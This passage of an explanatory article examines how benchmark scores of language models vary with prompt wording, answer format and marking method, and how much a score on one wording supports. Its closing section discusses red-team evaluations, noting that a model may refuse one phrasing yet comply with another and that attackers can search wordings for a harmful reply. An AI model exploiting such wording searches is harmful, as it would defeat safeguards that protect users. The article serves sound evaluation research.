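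The gaps between sets are weak evidence for this, as ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, and at that accuracy the best and worst of 50 sets of 100 independent questions would differ by about 17 points through chance alone, more than the observed gap. Some of the new questions were also harder. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template drew totals from 100 to 500. The post estimates that these larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all of that problem's arithmetic correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's actual drop across all problems was 5.9 points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-analysed 20 open-weight models and found that the reported drops were often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset, though it also identified specific kinds of failure.

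### Wrong answers or wrong marking?

Some of the sensitivity to instructions and formats comes from how testers mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates that varied the instruction and the answer format. They marked the answers both with rigid methods, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options or looked for an answer in a particular form, and with a second language model, which judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

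On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but this must be an error, because twelve scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The judge raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the rigid method could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable rankings.

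This is a serious objection to the early studies, since Sclar and colleagues mainly compared option probabilities and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many tasks. Strict marking is still appropriate when another program has to read the model's reply, because an answer in the wrong form is then a real failure.

However, Hua and colleagues' own check by human annotators shows that individual answers are much less stable than averages. The annotators marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. The figure was 88% for a benchmark of short factual questions and 52% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Changing the template therefore changed the result at least once on 27% of the questions overall, although Hua and colleagues present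 the figures as evidence of stability. These changes mostly cancel out in the average, and ordinary sampling can't explain them because Hua and colleagues had switched off random word choice.

Schwalbe and Schels's claim therefore holds better for a single answer than for an average score. A correct answer to one GPQA question is weak evidence that the model would answer it correctly under the other eleven templates, but the model's average score over many questions may hardly depend on the template.

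### Are newer models less sensitive?

Newer models appear less sensitive to some kinds of change, but typos still lower their scores. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open-weight models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst altered version in each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

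| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.3, 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Extra quotation marks or blank lines badly affect the smallest model in the table but hardly affect the two commercial ones. Paraphrases do little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. This largely agrees with Hua and colleagues' results, but a language model wrote the paraphrases, and they may have been easier to read than what people write. Word-level changes lower every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Each figure is for the worst version in its group, so a typical typo lowers the score by less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,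 typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 2%.

Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it reasoned in writing before answering, but its average drop under word-level changes only shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-5 ran with the least reasoning its settings allow, so it might do better with more. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures may overstate the sensitivity of the best current systems.

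On MMLU and GPQA, more than half the variance came from different results on the same question, while on the other four benchmarks it came mainly from some questions being harder than others. The researchers think this is because many models now have similar knowledge on MMLU and GPQA, so they increasingly differ in how they handle the form of a question. Among the six open-weight models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

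Adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems once seemed to have a much larger effect, but a later study found no clear effect. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' examples, someone picks kiwis on three days, and some models subtracted five kiwis because the problem mentioned that they were smaller than average. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so the new study used a model to write 945 similar clauses, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 irrelevant. On the questions with those 117 clauses, all three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

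GPT-4o's drop almost disappeared too, so the improvement comes from clearer questions, not from newer models. Unclear questions pose the same problem as large pixel changes, after which some images no longer fit their labels. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points, and filtering with a language model may have removed the clauses that mislead language models.

Two recent surveys conclude that the problem persists. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on valid instructions whose phrasing did not appear in training. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but they can be sensitive to the requested output format, the division of a task into turns, and the available tools. Tools matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over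 many steps. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs of agents often vary more than the usual formula predicts, which also makes chance harder to rule out.

### What a score on one wording supports

Suppose a model scores 80% with a benchmark's standard instruction. Testers write nine other wordings and run each of the ten on its own random sample of 400 questions. The scores are 70, 73, 75, 76, 78, 79, 80, 81, 83 and 85%, with a mean of 78% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Some of this variation would occur even if the wording had no effect:

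- sampling error of one score: √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 400) = 2.1 points, a variance of 4.3
- variance between the ten scores: 21.1
- variance left over for the wording: 21.1 − 4.3 = 16.8
- standard deviation due to the wording: √16.8 = 4.1 points

The model answers each question once, so the sampling error of 2.1 points already includes the randomness in its replies. Sampling error alone would typically spread ten scores over about 6 points instead of 15.

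The table shows what different tests would support at 95% confidence.

| Test | Claim about | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 400 questions | accuracy with that wording | 76% to 84% |
| One wording, 400 questions | average accuracy over wordings | 71% to 89% |
| One wording, 40,000 questions | average accuracy over wordings | 72% to 88% |
| Ten wordings, 40 questions each | average accuracy over wordings | 72% to 84% |
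| Ten wordings, 400 questions each | average accuracy over wordings | 75% to 81% |

Asking a hundred times as many questions in a single wording barely narrows the interval for the average, because the error due to the wording remains. Spreading the same 400 questions over ten wordings narrows it much more. Calculating the two wide intervals also requires the 4.1 points from the ten-wording test, which a tester with only one score can't estimate.

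The calculation treats the ten wordings as a random sample of the ones people use. If users make typos and the ten wordings contain none, the average will be too high. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also warn that the usual formula gives error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

The relevant interval depends on how the model is used. A company that builds one fixed instruction into its product needs to know the model's accuracy with that instruction, so a single-wording test is enough if it uses the same wording. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that such developers compare models using the instruction that works best for each. For a chatbot that receives instructions from millions of people, the average over wordings is more useful.

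### Tests of harmful behaviour

In a red-team evaluation, testers deliberately try to get harmful replies from a model. Developers often cite a clean result, with no harmful replies, as evidence that the model is safe to release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about use from such a test:

- **Statistical sufficiency:** there are enough test prompts to tell a real difference from chance.
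- **Distributional validity:** the test prompts represent the prompts in use.
- **Structural generalisation:** the model's good behaviour extends beyond the particular prompts in the test.

Whether a test has enough prompts to support a statistical claim is mostly unrelated to robustness. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench test, the earlier calculation for failure rates supports only the claim that its harm rate is below about 0.6%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on a test of this size.

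Robustness does affect this condition when many test prompts are rewordings of each other. Kaur uses a standard correction for grouped data. If n prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the test is worth about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent prompts. For 520 prompts in groups of ten:

- with ρ = 0.1: 520 ÷ 1.9 = 274
- with ρ = 1: 520 ÷ 10 = 52

If a model responds the same way to all ten wordings of a request, testers learn as much from one wording as from all ten, but they have still tried only 52 different requests. If the model is sensitive to wording, each version adds information, but a refusal of one shows less about how the model would respond to the others.

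Random variation in a model's replies causes a similar problem. Kaur cites a published evaluation of Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts led to a reply that counted as more harmful than a refusal. The testers had sampled five replies per prompt, and for one of the four prompts, only about half of the replies were that harmful. The count can therefore be used to estimate the share of prompts that can produce such a reply, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. It can't be used to estimate the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

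To assess distributional validity, Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had a text similarity score of about 0.18 with each other and about 0.06 with the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used instead.

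As with altered images, robustness can make up for a mismatch between test prompts and the prompts people actually use only when the latter are rewordings of the tested requests and each request is as common in use as in the test. A model that refuses every wording of the tested requests may still comply with a request that was not in the test.

Robustness is most directly relevant to structural generalisation. A model may have learned to refuse a particular phrasing without learning to refuse the request itself. Kaur therefore recommends reporting how consistently the model behaves across equivalent prompts. An average over wordings is not enough, because someone who wants a harmful reply can search for a wording that produces one. Testers can't try every wording, so their search, like an attack on an image network, can reveal a weakness but can't prove there is none. Consistency across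 rewordings also doesn't show how the model would respond to a new kind of attack. Kaur asks developers to report that separately, as the difference in success rate between known kinds of attack and kinds held back from development.
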